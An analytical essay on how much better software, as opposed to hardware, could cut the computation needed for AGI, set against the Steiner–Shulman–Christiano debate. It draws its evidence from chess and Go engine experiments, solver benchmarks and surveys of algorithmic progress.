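He does have a good example in the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate it perfectly struggled to do so in real time on a 3-gigahertz computer. Rougher imitations had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. The perfect imitation needed a processor about 120 times faster, though most players would hardly notice the difference.

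Some tasks need far less computation than the human brain performs. Byrnes quotes a 2018 remark by Christiano that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess. Christiano thought that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knew how much better.

Yudkowsky made his most extreme claims in a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which Byrnes quotes. He said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if the best humans could do, after a hundred or a thousand years of work, was AGI on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knew of no written argument for either claim.

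One objection to the 286 is that it could not process video in real time. Video at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second has about nine million pixels a second. Three operations on each pixel would take 28 million operations a second, but a 286 ran at around ten million clock cycles a second. This is a stronger argument against good eyesight than against intelligence, because much intellectual work needs no camera, and video at 160 by 120 pixels and ten frames a second has only about 200,000 pixels a second.

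Memory is a harder problem, because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes and Byrnes doubts that anyone could fit enough knowledge of the world into that space. A fast machine might work out facts it hadn't stored, but a 286 is too slow. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, over 600 times what the chip can address. After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes. A useful mind might need much less than a person stores. The same objection applies to a home computer from 1995, which commonly had 8 or 16 megabytes of working memory, though it could also keep rarely used facts on a hard disk.

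Both of Yudkowsky's claims are about running a finished mind, so we need an estimate of training compute to compare them with evolution or a lifetime. Suppose a 1995 computer performs 10^8 operations per second, about one for each cycle of a 100-megahertz chip, and could learn everything it needs in the 10^9 seconds a person takes. The total is 10^17 operations. Yudkowsky did not claim this, and the true minimum could be higher or lower. A programmer who copied a complete mind out of a textbook from the future would need almost no training compute, but only because whoever wrote the textbook had already done the work. Leaving out that work is like leaving out BERT's training when counting the compute used to produce DistilBERT.

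### The gaps in orders of magnitude

The table gives the distance from each starting point to three possible minimums. The neural network and genome rows each show how much software could still improve if that row's starting point were the true requirement with 2020 methods.

| Starting point (FLOP) | To a lifetime at 10^15 FLOP/s (10^24) | To a lifetime at Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s (10^23) | To 10^9 seconds on a 1995 computer (10^17) |
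|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution, Yudkowsky's figure (10^43) | 19 | 20 | 26 |
| Evolution, Cotra's figure (10^41) | 17 | 18 | 24 |
| Neural network, long horizon (10^38) | 14 | 15 | 21 |
| Neural network, medium horizon (10^34.5) | 10.5 | 11.5 | 17.5 |
| Genome (10^33.5) | 9.5 | 10.5 | 16.5 |
| Neural network, short horizon (10^31) | 7 | 8 | 14 |

A gap in the table exceeds twenty orders of magnitude only if the best software can learn on a 1995 computer and the starting point is either evolution or the largest of the neural-network estimates. The long-horizon row is a partial exception to the idea that a gap this large requires near-total ignorance, because it assumes methods that researchers already had in 2020. Its gap is only one order of magnitude above twenty, which is well within the error of either number, and Cotra gave the long-horizon estimate a weight of 15 per cent.

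The gap is smaller if we count only the computing power needed to run AGI. The top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 80 per cent range is 10^25 FLOP/s, which is seventeen orders of magnitude above a 1995 home computer and about nineteen above a 286 that manages a million operations a second. So if Steiner meant the hardware for running a finished AGI, the gap is less than twenty orders of magnitude even when we combine this very pessimistic estimate with Yudkowsky's most optimistic claim.

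### Starting from the methods of the 2020s

Researchers have already closed much of the gap between evolution's computing needs and the lowest estimates, because they know how to train neural networks. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how far software could still improve after the arrival of an AI that can do all the work of AI researchers. It assumes that training this AI takes 10^28 FLOP. That is only four orders of magnitude more than the computation in a human lifetime, five more than in Byrnes's version of a lifetime, and eleven more than a 1995 computer could do in 10^9 seconds. If the training run were a hundred times smaller, each of these gaps would be two orders of magnitude narrower.

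Forethought widens the four orders to a range of two to six, to allow for uncertainty about the brain and the training run. It then lists ways in which software could learn more efficiently than a person does:

| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More training data for a brain of this size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending all the learning time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
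| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The brain's physical constraints include slow signals and the inability of one part to reuse connections that another part has learned. Multiplying the low figures gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Forethought cuts the upper end to 10 because some of the gains probably overlap. Adding the gap to human learning brings the total to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

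The first item in the list is the largest and one of the most doubtful. It rests on the Chinchilla rule, a finding that language models learn most efficiently with about 20 pieces of text for every parameter. A brain has around 10^14 synapses but, at one piece of experience a second, receives only about 10^9 pieces in thirty years. If the rule applied to brains, a smaller brain with much more experience could reach the same ability with four or five orders of magnitude less computation. Byrnes thinks the rule is unlikely to apply even approximately, because the brain seems to learn differently from a language model. The other items multiply to between three and nine orders of magnitude.

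Forethought's total, unlike the gaps in the previous table, describes how much more capable an AI could become on a fixed amount of computation, expressed as the extra computation that would otherwise have been necessary. Steiner's claim is about reaching a fixed ability with less computation. If the two were equivalent, a gain of sixteen orders of magnitude would cut 10^28 FLOP to 10^12, which a 1995 home computer would finish in under three hours. It is much easier to believe that better software could turn a huge training run into something far beyond human ability than that it could train a human-level mind on that computer. Forethought rules out expert-level thinking on the computing power of a basic calculator.

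Cotra assumed much less room for improvement. In her forecast, software could cut the requirement by 2100 by at most about three orders of magnitude from the medium-horizon figure, four from the long-horizon figure and five from the evolution figure. The published allowances for future software therefore range from about three to sixteen orders of magnitude, short of twenty, and all of them rest heavily on judgement.

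### What a gain of twenty orders would require

We can also take Steiner's number as given and ask how little computation would be left for training an AGI.

| Starting point (FLOP) | Left after a gain of 10^20 | Equivalent brain activity at 10^15 FLOP/s | Time on a 1995 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^43 | 10^23 | 3 years | 32 million years |
| 10^41 | 10^21 | 12 days | 300,000 years |
| 10^38 | 10^18 | 17 minutes | 300 years |
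| 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^14 | a third of a second | 5 weeks |
| 10^28 | 10^8 | a ten-millionth of a second | 1 second |

Starting from 10^43 FLOP, a software gain of twenty orders of magnitude would require a mind that learns about ten times as efficiently as a person, which is not outlandish. Starting from Cotra's medium-horizon estimate for 2020 methods, the same gain would mean that a 1995 home computer could train an AGI from scratch in five weeks. Starting from a training run of 10^28 FLOP, it would mean that the same computer could train one in a second, which nobody has suggested is possible.

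Steiner set no starting date, so whether it is fair to start from evolution depends on what he was answering. Shulman's comment was about what had driven progress in AI over its whole history, so it is natural to count from a very crude method. A forecaster in 1960 who knew of nothing better than an evolutionary tournament could reasonably have supposed that software would one day cut the computing needed by twenty orders of magnitude.

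But the debate was also about Cotra's forecast, and only gains made after 2020 matter to that. Her starting software already included gradient descent, so its savings can't bring AGI any closer than she predicted. If only later gains count, a gap above twenty orders of magnitude requires both her assumptions about neural networks that demand the most computing and a mind that learns on a 1995 computer. Smaller gains would still upset the forecast. At the pace Cotra assumed, better software would take 33 to 50 years to cut computing needs by five orders of magnitude, and a new method might do it much sooner.

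## Measuring software gains in chess and Go

Chess gives a direct way to measure how much computation better software saves, because an old program and a new one can play each other on the same machine. Steiner, Shulman and Christiano all used chess results in their argument.

### How a chess experiment works

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. The difference d between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half:

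Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent, and one rated 1,000 points above about 99.7 per cent. Ratings also depend on who plays whom. Two versions of the chess program Stockfish are 631 points apart when rated on games between Stockfish versions, but only 379 points apart on a list that includes many other programs.

A chess program, or engine, looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. Each extra level of depth multiplies the number of positions. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) cites an estimate that an engine needs to run six times faster to look one level deeper. Experimenters measure an engine's computation by the number of positions it examines per move, which is its speed multiplied by its thinking time. To imitate a computer a hundred times slower, they give the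 engine a hundredth of the time. They have to limit memory separately, because cutting the time doesn't reduce the memory the engine can use.

### Stockfish on the computers of the 1990s

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, ran 10,000 games in which Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, played slower versions of itself and a series of older engines. He wanted to find the slowest machine on which it could play as well as Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would reach Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at 68 million instructions a second. A 486 home computer from 1994 runs about 70 million, so with this later software it could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did.

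A year later, Hippke (2021) repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* and published the steps. He started from a rating list that rated Stockfish 8 at 3,302 when it examined 17.5 million positions per move. He then halved its thinking time, played it against the version with twice the time, and subtracted the difference in rating. He did this twelve times. Each row below covers four halvings, a sixteenfold cut in computation.

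| Positions examined per move | Rating | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million down to 1.1 million | 3,302 to 3,205 | 24 points |
| 1.1 million down to 68,000 | 3,205 to 2,802 | 101 points |
| 68,000 down to 4,300 | 2,802 to 1,903 | 225 points |

In the rerun, Hippke used benchmarks of Stockfish itself on old chips instead of the chips' instruction speeds, and found that Stockfish needed a home computer from 1997, not 1994, to match Kasparov. The home-computer programs of the day matched him in about 2006, so Hippke puts the software lead at about ten years. The 1997 date is uncertain, because one of his benchmarks suggests that a 1995 computer may have been enough. In that benchmark, a 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 examines 6,200 positions a second. At 22.5 seconds a move, the pace behind the 3,302 rating, it would examine 140,000 positions a move, which corresponds to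 a rating of nearly 2,980 in his results.

Hippke estimates that better software cut the computation needed by two to three orders of magnitude compared with past home-computer engines. The gain over Deep Blue is larger. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) report in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Stockfish 8 examines 6,200 a second on the 1995 Pentium and 127,000 on a Pentium III from 1999. If Stockfish 8 could match Kasparov on a home computer from between those years, better software cut the positions needed by a factor of 1,600 to 32,000. This comparison is crude because Deep Blue used special-purpose chess chips and some positions take more work than others.

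Engines that use neural networks lose more strength on slow machines than other engines do. Hippke reports that one of them, Leela Chess Zero, reaches a rating of about 3,000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium. Stockfish 8 needs half as much computation to reach the same rating. Some old machines could not run a large network at all. Still, 3,000 is well above Kasparov's rating, so the newer method keeps much of its advantage on a chip from the 1990s.

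### Fritz against Stockfish

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000 for a pair of experiments to separate better software from software that is only better adapted to bigger computers. In the first, a new engine gets less and less computation until it only just beats an old engine running on old hardware. This measures improvement at the job the old engine was designed for. In the second, the old engine gets more and more computation until it can compete with the new engine on new hardware. The ratio of the old engine's computation to the new engine's should be bigger in the second experiment, because it also includes the benefit of adapting to larger machines.

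A reader pointed out that Hippke had already done much of the first experiment. In the thread under Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano used Hippke's graphs to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. He concluded that Stockfish 8 could have won that championship with about 50 times less computation than Fritz used. With modern hardware and the same software, the winner could have spent far less than a thousandth as much on computation. By this measure, software contributed 1.7 orders of magnitude and hardware more than three. A 50-fold reduction between 1995 and 2016 means the computation needed halved every 3.7 years, slower than the two to three years Cotra assumed.

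Christiano added that the ranking reverses if the target is the playing strength of 2015, because an old engine's scaling curve flattens before it gets there. He didn't give a ratio, but Hippke's results show how large it could be. Doubling Stockfish 8's computation from 8.7 to 17.5 million positions a move added only 14 points. An engine that kept gaining 14 points per doubling would need about 66 doublings, or twenty orders of magnitude more computation, to make up 930 points. Chess could therefore produce a software gain as large as Steiner's, but only if we extrapolate far beyond any game ever played.

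Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tried to measure the second ratio. He set Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish on a modern machine, but Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the gap was too large to measure this way. He then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the newer one, which means software had halved the requirement roughly every 19 months. Good home processors became about eight times faster over the same period.

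At that pace, a gain of twenty orders of magnitude would take 106 years, compared with about 250 at the pace of the Fritz comparison. The faster pace comes from games of 30 seconds or less. Stockfish 13 also includes a neural network, and the factor of 32 does not count the computing used to train it.

Hardware seems to have mattered much more in a historical study by Thompson and colleagues, which covered 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ten times more computation went with 242 more rating points, and differences in computation accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. The other 12 per cent doesn't measure software's contribution. Programs and computers improved over the same decades, and the statistical fit included only computation, so the 88 per cent also includes software progress that happened at the same time. Hippke avoided this problem by changing either hardware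 or software and holding the other fixed. Grace estimated that hardware was responsible for about half of the progress in chess over four decades, but described the estimates as very noisy.

### Whether new programs work on old machines

For engines without neural networks, Hippke's results mostly support Steiner's claim, in reply to Shulman, that Stockfish stays ahead on old machines until they run out of memory. But memory matters less than Steiner suggests. Hippke's first test gave Stockfish a gigabyte, which almost no 486 had, but in a later post he reports that changing the memory setting usually lowers the rating by only a few points.

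Shulman also has some support. Hippke found that the gap between old and new software narrows on the very slow computers of the 1980s, on which no program can do much. This may be partly because nobody optimizes modern engines for such machines. Hippke thinks adapting Stockfish 8 to old chips might make it a few times more efficient.

A program that runs on an old machine may also have been hard to develop on one. Stockfish's developers test their changes by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on the computers of 1995. Some of the factor of 50 therefore depended on cheap hardware, even though the finished program can run on older machines. This fits a weaker version of the lockstep view, in which faster machines help programmers find better software but don't determine when they find it or how much it saves.

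### Steiner's toy model

Steiner answered Christiano's results with a rough formula for an engine's rating. C is computation, t is time, and he ignored all constants:

rating = log(log C) + t

The double logarithm plausibly comes from the way programs search. Search depth grows with the logarithm of computation, because each level multiplies the number of positions. If each extra level adds less to the rating than the one before, the rating may grow with the logarithm of depth. The second term, t, represents software progress at a steady rate.

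Steiner then assumed that computation grows exponentially, C = e^t. Log C is then just t, which gives

rating = log t + t

growth rate of the rating = 1/t + 1

The 1/t term comes from hardware and the 1 from software. At t = 0.5 hardware adds twice as much as software, at t = 1 they add the same amount, and at t = 10 hardware adds a tenth as much. So one steady process can seem to be driven mainly by hardware early on and mainly by software later.

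The model also produces enormous software gains, though Steiner didn't work this out in the thread. Suppose an engine has software that is one unit of time out of date. To get the same rating as the new engine it needs

log(log C_old) − 1 = log(log C_new)

log C_old = 2.718 × log C_new

If the new engine uses 10^12 operations, the old one needs 10^32.6 to match it, a gain of more than twenty orders of magnitude. If the old engine uses 10^12, the new one can match it with 10^4.4, a gain of only 7.6 orders.

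These numbers depend on strong assumptions. Nobody has worked out how many years one unit of the model's time represents. The formula also assumes that new software adds the same number of points on every machine, but Hippke found that the advantage shrinks on very slow ones, and the formula fits his results poorly. If C is the number of positions per move, the benefit of a doubling should fall by about half between the slowest and fastest versions of Stockfish 8, but it fell from 335 points to 14. Hippke fitted his own double-logarithmic curve, with constants that vary from engine to engine, so the general shape may be right. Steiner himself warned against spending too long on guesses about chess, because other problems may scale differently.

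### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go programs improved less evenly than chess programs. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and one amateur rank is worth about one stone. Grace found that programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, and that roughly half of the gain came from hardware. But in a series of prize matches against strong young players, the smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and in another period it didn't change for three years.

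Thompson and colleagues found that ten times more computation went with 246 more rating points in Go, nearly the same gain as in chess, but that computation explained only 49 per cent of the variation in the Go programs' strength. Bursts of new ideas, such as the tree search that programmers introduced in 2006, would lower that percentage, and so would poor records of how strong the programs were.

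AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, combined tree search with two kinds of neural network, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that it won 99.8 per cent of its games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Without looking ahead, its networks played as well as the best programs that simulated thousands of random games. This greatly reduces the computation needed to play, but the comparison leaves out the computation used to train the networks.

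Hardware also contributed a lot. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, notes that AlphaGo's rating ranged from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional, depending only on the hardware it ran on. The smallest version used 48 CPUs and one GPU, and was only slightly stronger than two of the best earlier programs, Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Brundage doubts that the same algorithms could have produced a superhuman player ten or twenty years earlier, which supports Shulman's view that new methods require new hardware.

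### The 2006 Go challenge

Yudkowsky proposed testing Cotra's halving time by trying to play Go at a professional level with only the technology of 2006 and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. That factor equals three or four halvings, roughly the number her assumption implies for the decade before AlphaGo. Nobody appears to have run the test. Yudkowsky doesn't say whether he means the computation used to train AlphaGo or to play, or whether the test allows the tree search invented in 2006.

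Without that tree search, the attempt would almost certainly fail, because faster processors had done little for Go programs in the years before it. With it, we can roughly estimate the effect of more computation during play. Brundage found no earlier program that relied on ordinary processors and used more than about 36 of them. Using 8 or 16 times AlphaGo's 1,920 processors would be an increase of 430 to 850 times, or about nine or ten doublings. Grace reports gains of around 100 points per doubling. If every doubling added that much, a tree-search program from just before AlphaGo that needed 1,000 more points to reach professional strength would come close.

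However, the experiments Grace cites also show the gains shrinking. If each doubling added 10 per cent less than the last, nine or ten doublings would add only 610 to 650 points, and no amount of hardware would add the full 1,000. If half of the gain of one stone a year came from software, a program from 2006 would also start four or five stones behind because it would lack later ideas. AlphaGo's graphics processors would add more computation than this estimate counts, but it isn't clear how well a program from 2006 could have used them.

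A commenter under Christiano's proposal reported that KataGo, a neural-network program, plays at a strong amateur rank on one processor core with almost no search, and that old engines can't reach that rank even on large clusters. The second claim seems overstated for the programs of 2015, which Brundage places in the high amateur range, but it is plausible for those of 2006.

Yudkowsky is therefore probably right that 8 to 16 times the computation would not be enough, though nobody knows how much would be. The answer also depends on whether the 2006 team is allowed to invent new methods. The same commenter argued that KataGo's basic algorithms are old, and that neural networks took over mainly because new hardware made them practical. Programmers in 2006 with AlphaGo's machines might have developed something similar.

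### What games can show about AGI

Results from games are weak evidence of how large the gains for AGI would be. A chess program has the exact rules and can simulate any line of play, so more computation can make up for poor evaluation of positions. Someone designing a drug or running a company can't simulate the results as reliably. The chess engine experiments also measure the computation needed to play, whereas Cotra's forecast depends on the computation needed for training.

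Another commenter objected to Christiano's choice of chess. The commenter argued that chess has good records of steady progress because it never had a single huge breakthrough, so anyone who studies it for its data will underestimate what one idea can do. The commenter said that one paper had cut the computation needed for some other problems by twenty orders of magnitude, but gave no example. Christiano replied that he knew of very few such cases among problems anyone cared about, because researchers had found the breakthroughs before the problems mattered. He expected AI that helps with research to resemble chess or image recognition more than multiplication.

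If Christiano is right, a sudden gain of that size is unlikely now that so many people are working on AI. But his argument doesn't limit the total gain over the crudest methods, because that total includes whatever researchers discovered while few people were paying attention.

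## Measuring software gains in optimisation and other classical algorithms

The commenter claimed that one paper had cut some computations by twenty orders of magnitude. Gains of that size are common in the theory of algorithms, and textbooks include examples, but they are very rare among problems that people were already paying to solve with computers.

### The determinant of a 25 by 25 matrix

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the determinant is a single number calculated from a square matrix. It shows, for example, whether a set of linear equations has exactly one solution. One way to calculate it, cofactor expansion, turns a determinant of size 25 into 25 determinants of size 24, each of those into 24 determinants of size 23, and so on. This takes about 25! (25 × 24 × … × 1) steps, or 1.6 × 10^25.

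To compute the determinant of a 25 × 25 matrix, Gaussian elimination subtracts multiples of each row from the rows below it until every entry under the diagonal is zero, then multiplies the diagonal entries together. For each of the 25 columns it changes up to 25 rows of 25 numbers, so it takes about 25^3 steps, or 1.6 × 10^4. That is 21 orders of magnitude fewer than cofactor expansion takes. A supercomputer that performs 10^17 operations a second would need five years for the cofactor expansion, while a home computer from 1995 could do the elimination in under a thousandth of a second.

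| Size n | Cofactor expansion (n!) | Expansion with stored results (n × 2^n) | Elimination (n^3) | Gain of elimination over plain expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 × 10^6 | 10^4 | 10^3 | 3,600 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^7 | 8 × 10^3 | 3 × 10^14 |
| 25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^8 | 1.6 × 10^4 | 10^21 |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^10 | 2.7 × 10^4 | 10^28 |

Going from 25 rows to 26 multiplies the work of cofactor expansion by 26 but adds only about 12 per cent to the work of elimination. The work of elimination grows polynomially, as a fixed power of the number of rows, n. Exponential growth multiplies the work by a fixed factor each time n rises by one, and the n! growth of cofactor expansion is faster still. Replacing exponential growth with polynomial growth can therefore produce a gain of any size, if the problem is large enough.

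Most of this gain comes from the choice of starting software. Cofactor expansion computes the same small determinants repeatedly. Storing each result saves sixteen orders of magnitude, leaving about 8 × 10^8 steps at size 25. Elimination improves on that by less than five orders.

Nobody ever saved this much money, either. Elimination appears in a Chinese mathematics book about two thousand years old, written long before anyone had defined a determinant or built a computer. If cofactor expansion had been the only method, people would not have computed 25 by 25 determinants, since no one would pay for five years of a supercomputer to get one number.

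### Measured gains in planning software

Linear programming is a way to choose quantities, such as how much of each product a factory should make, to maximise profit or minimise cost within a set of limits. PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report to the US president from his science advisers, gives a famous example, which the blog post *Big Problems With Big Iron* (2011) quotes. Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation, describes a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. He attributes a factor of about 1,000 in this 43-million-fold improvement to faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 to better algorithms.

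The 82-year figure seems to be a calculation. Slides from Gurobi (2015), a company that sells optimisation software, show timings for three versions of the solver CPLEX on one 2-gigahertz computer. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, to account for the slower processors of 1988, gives 82 years.

The model had about 1.6 million variables, so a computer from 1988 probably couldn't have held it in memory. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, report that the largest model a computer with 512 megabytes of memory could handle in a 1999 study had about 1.7 million variables. Grace also thinks Grötschel very likely chose his example because its speed-up was large. Even so, a gain of 4.6 orders of magnitude in fifteen years, measured on one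 machine, is impressive for software that businesses were already using.

Later progress was slower. Koch and colleagues ran solvers from around 2001 and from 2020 on the same modern computer, using the fastest solver from each period for each problem. On average, the newer solvers were about 9 times faster at linear programming and about 50 times faster at mixed-integer programming, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of warehouses to open. Hardware improved about twentyfold over the same period.

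The factor of 50 comes only from problems that both generations could solve within a day, which were 105 out of 339. In the newest collection of 240 problems, the old solvers failed on 149, and the new ones solved those in 104 seconds on average. Anyone who wants a single speed-up for the whole collection has to decide how long the old solvers "took" on problems they never finished. Koch and colleagues show how much this matters:

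- Counting each failure as one hour, the time limit, gives a speed-up of 37.
- Raising the limit to 24 hours gives 335.
- Keeping the 24-hour limit but counting each failure as a hundred times the limit gives 8,125.

They decline to combine the two groups of problems into one figure because nobody knows which of the old solvers might have finished after a week and which after a billion years.

This may explain a large disagreement between earlier measurements. One study that Koch and colleagues summarise compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX and found that the newer one was on average 68 times faster on mixed-integer problems. But the older version solved only 15 per cent of a set of 1,852 problems within the time limit. Grace describes tests of successive versions from the same years, apparently on the same set, in which speed roughly doubled every year, or rose about 65,000-fold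 over the sixteen years.

Better software sped up hard problems more than easy ones. Between the 1997 and 2002 versions of CPLEX, the average speed-up was 12-fold, but for problems that had taken the older version more than 27 hours it was 528-fold. A solver for mixed-integer problems searches a tree of possible choices, and a good new idea cuts off whole branches, so the gain is largest where the old method did the most unnecessary work, as with the determinant. On one problem in the study by Koch and colleagues, the number of branching points fell from 28,354 to 1, and the time fell from 32 hours on an old computer to under 3 seconds on a new one.

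### Old solvers on new computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested software against hardware more directly. A SAT solver looks for a way to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Engineers use such solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs. The researchers ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019, and three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

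| | On the 1999 computer | On the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, problems solved by each | 37 to 73 | 71 to 93 |
| New solvers, problems solved by each | 77 to 106 | 188 to 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better individually than the old solvers on the new computer. But each group solved 124 problems in total, counting every problem that at least one of its solvers solved, so twenty years of software progress helped about as much as twenty years of hardware progress.

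The results also bear on Steiner and Shulman's argument about whether new programs need new machines. All three new solvers beat all three old ones on the 1999 computer, which supports Steiner. But MapleSAT, which won a solver competition in 2019, was the best of the new solvers on the modern machine and the worst on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware. The comparison also excluded recent competition problems that were too large for the old computer, so it didn't cover the problems for which modern solvers and machines are most useful together.

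In theory, the problem these programs solve has hardly become easier. No known method is guaranteed to be much faster than trying all 2^n settings on every formula with n variables. The solvers improved by exploiting structure in the formulas people care about, and a survey of theoretical guarantees would not show this progress.

### Comparing progress across fields

Grace looked at six areas: SAT solving, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. Gains from software were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, Robin Hanson attributes the similarity to faster computers letting programmers explore more ideas.

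Progress varied widely around these averages. SAT solvers in competitions improved by only 5 to 15 per cent a year. At the other extreme, Grace quotes a report on simulations of spin systems, which are simple models of magnetic materials. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers sped up these simulations by three orders of magnitude, and better algorithms added another seven. The report was written to support public spending on scientific simulation, so its examples probably show faster progress than was typical of the field. Grace warns more generally that problems picked after the fact tend to show faster progress than problems picked in advance.

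| Problem | Period | Software gain | Average time to halve the computation | Time to gain 10^20 at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin-system simulation | 1970–1995 | 10,000,000 | 1.1 years | 70 years |
| Grötschel's planning model | 1988–2003 | 43,000 | 1 year | 65 years |
| Mixed-integer programming | about 2001–2020 | 50 | 3.5 years | 235 years |
| Linear programming | about 2001–2020 | 9 | 6 years | 420 years |

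None of these measured gains comes close to twenty orders of magnitude. The last column is only an illustration, since we have no reason to expect any of these rates to last that long. Progress in linear programming slowed sharply after the period covered by Grötschel's example.

To get a less selective picture, Sherry and Thompson (2021) went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers for *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*. They found 113 families of algorithms, each a group of methods for the same problem, and calculated how many operations the methods need in the worst case. About half of the families had improved little or not at all. But 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, mostly because a polynomial method replaced an exponential one.

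One such family arranges items in a search tree so that a computer can find them quickly. The obvious way to find the best arrangement takes exponential time. Faster hardware can't match the improvements made in 1971, when the computer scientist Donald Knuth published a polynomial method and two other researchers reduced the running time to n log n, which grows only slightly faster than the number of items.

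Software gains can be huge even when the first algorithm takes polynomial rather than exponential time. The maximum subarray problem asks which unbroken stretch of a list of numbers has the largest sum. For a list of n numbers, the first method, from 1977, took n^3 steps, and by 1982 there was one that took n steps. For a million numbers, this is a trillion-fold gain. Computing Community Consortium (2024) contrasts it with a gain of about 30,000-fold from thirty years of hardware improvements. For ten billion numbers, the software gain would be twenty orders of magnitude.

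For most algorithm families, the size of the improvement depends on the size of the problem. Sherry and Thompson found that 18 per cent of families had improved faster than hardware for problems with a thousand items, 30 per cent for a million and 43 per cent for a billion. The typical family improved by 6 per cent a year at a thousand items and 28 per cent at a billion.

These are calculations on paper, and they usually leave out constant factors, such as whether a method takes 2n steps or 200n. Sherry and Thompson checked the constants for 65 per cent of the families and found that they made little difference on average. The survey covers only exact methods, which guarantee the best answer, so it excludes chess programs and neural networks. Sherry and Thompson suggest that researchers may have moved from exact methods to approximate ones, which would help explain why improvements became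 rarer after the 1970s.

On average, an algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Sherry and Thompson contrast these "large, but infrequent" steps with the smooth progress of hardware. Grace, however, found fairly smooth progress on a scale of years. The two findings are compatible because a commercial solver combines many small ideas and its developers test it on hundreds of problems, which averages out the jumps.

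### When a gain has a ceiling

Some families stopped improving because their methods were already as good as possible. Finding the maximum subarray of n numbers takes at least n steps, because any number could change the answer and so a method must read them all. The 1982 method therefore can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

Sorting has a less obvious limit. Suppose a program can learn about a list only by comparing two items at a time. A list of n different items can be in any of n! orders, and each comparison has two possible results, so in the worst case it rules out no more than half of the remaining orders. The program therefore needs at least log2(n!) comparisons, or about 18.5 million for a million items. Merge sort, which divides the list, sorts the parts and merges them, needs at most about 19 million, so a better algorithm could save only about 3 per cent of the comparisons.

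Bubble sort, a crude method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, makes about 500 billion comparisons on the same list. The best possible method would therefore improve on bubble sort by a factor of about 27,000, and existing methods already achieve nearly all of that gain.

A proof like this applies only to the kind of method it describes, so a programmer can sometimes get around a lower bound by using information that isn't part of the proof's assumptions. If the items are whole numbers between 1 and 100, for example, a program can count how many times each value occurs and write out each value that many times, in order. It never compares two items, and the number of steps grows only in proportion to n.

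### A surprising result with a tiny gain

Computer scientists have proved few useful lower bounds on the number of steps a problem requires, so they often assume that a problem is hard because decades of work have not produced a much faster algorithm. One such problem is 3SUM, the task of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n^2 steps for a list of n numbers. Researchers had improved on that only by factors that grow extremely slowly with n, and many based further work on the hypothesis that nobody could reduce the exponent below 2.

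In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the 3SUM hypothesis in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with an algorithm that takes on the order of n^1.9992 steps. Claude, an AI model developed by Anthropic, discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. They had earlier tried similar approaches without success. The same idea refuted the corresponding hypothesis about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

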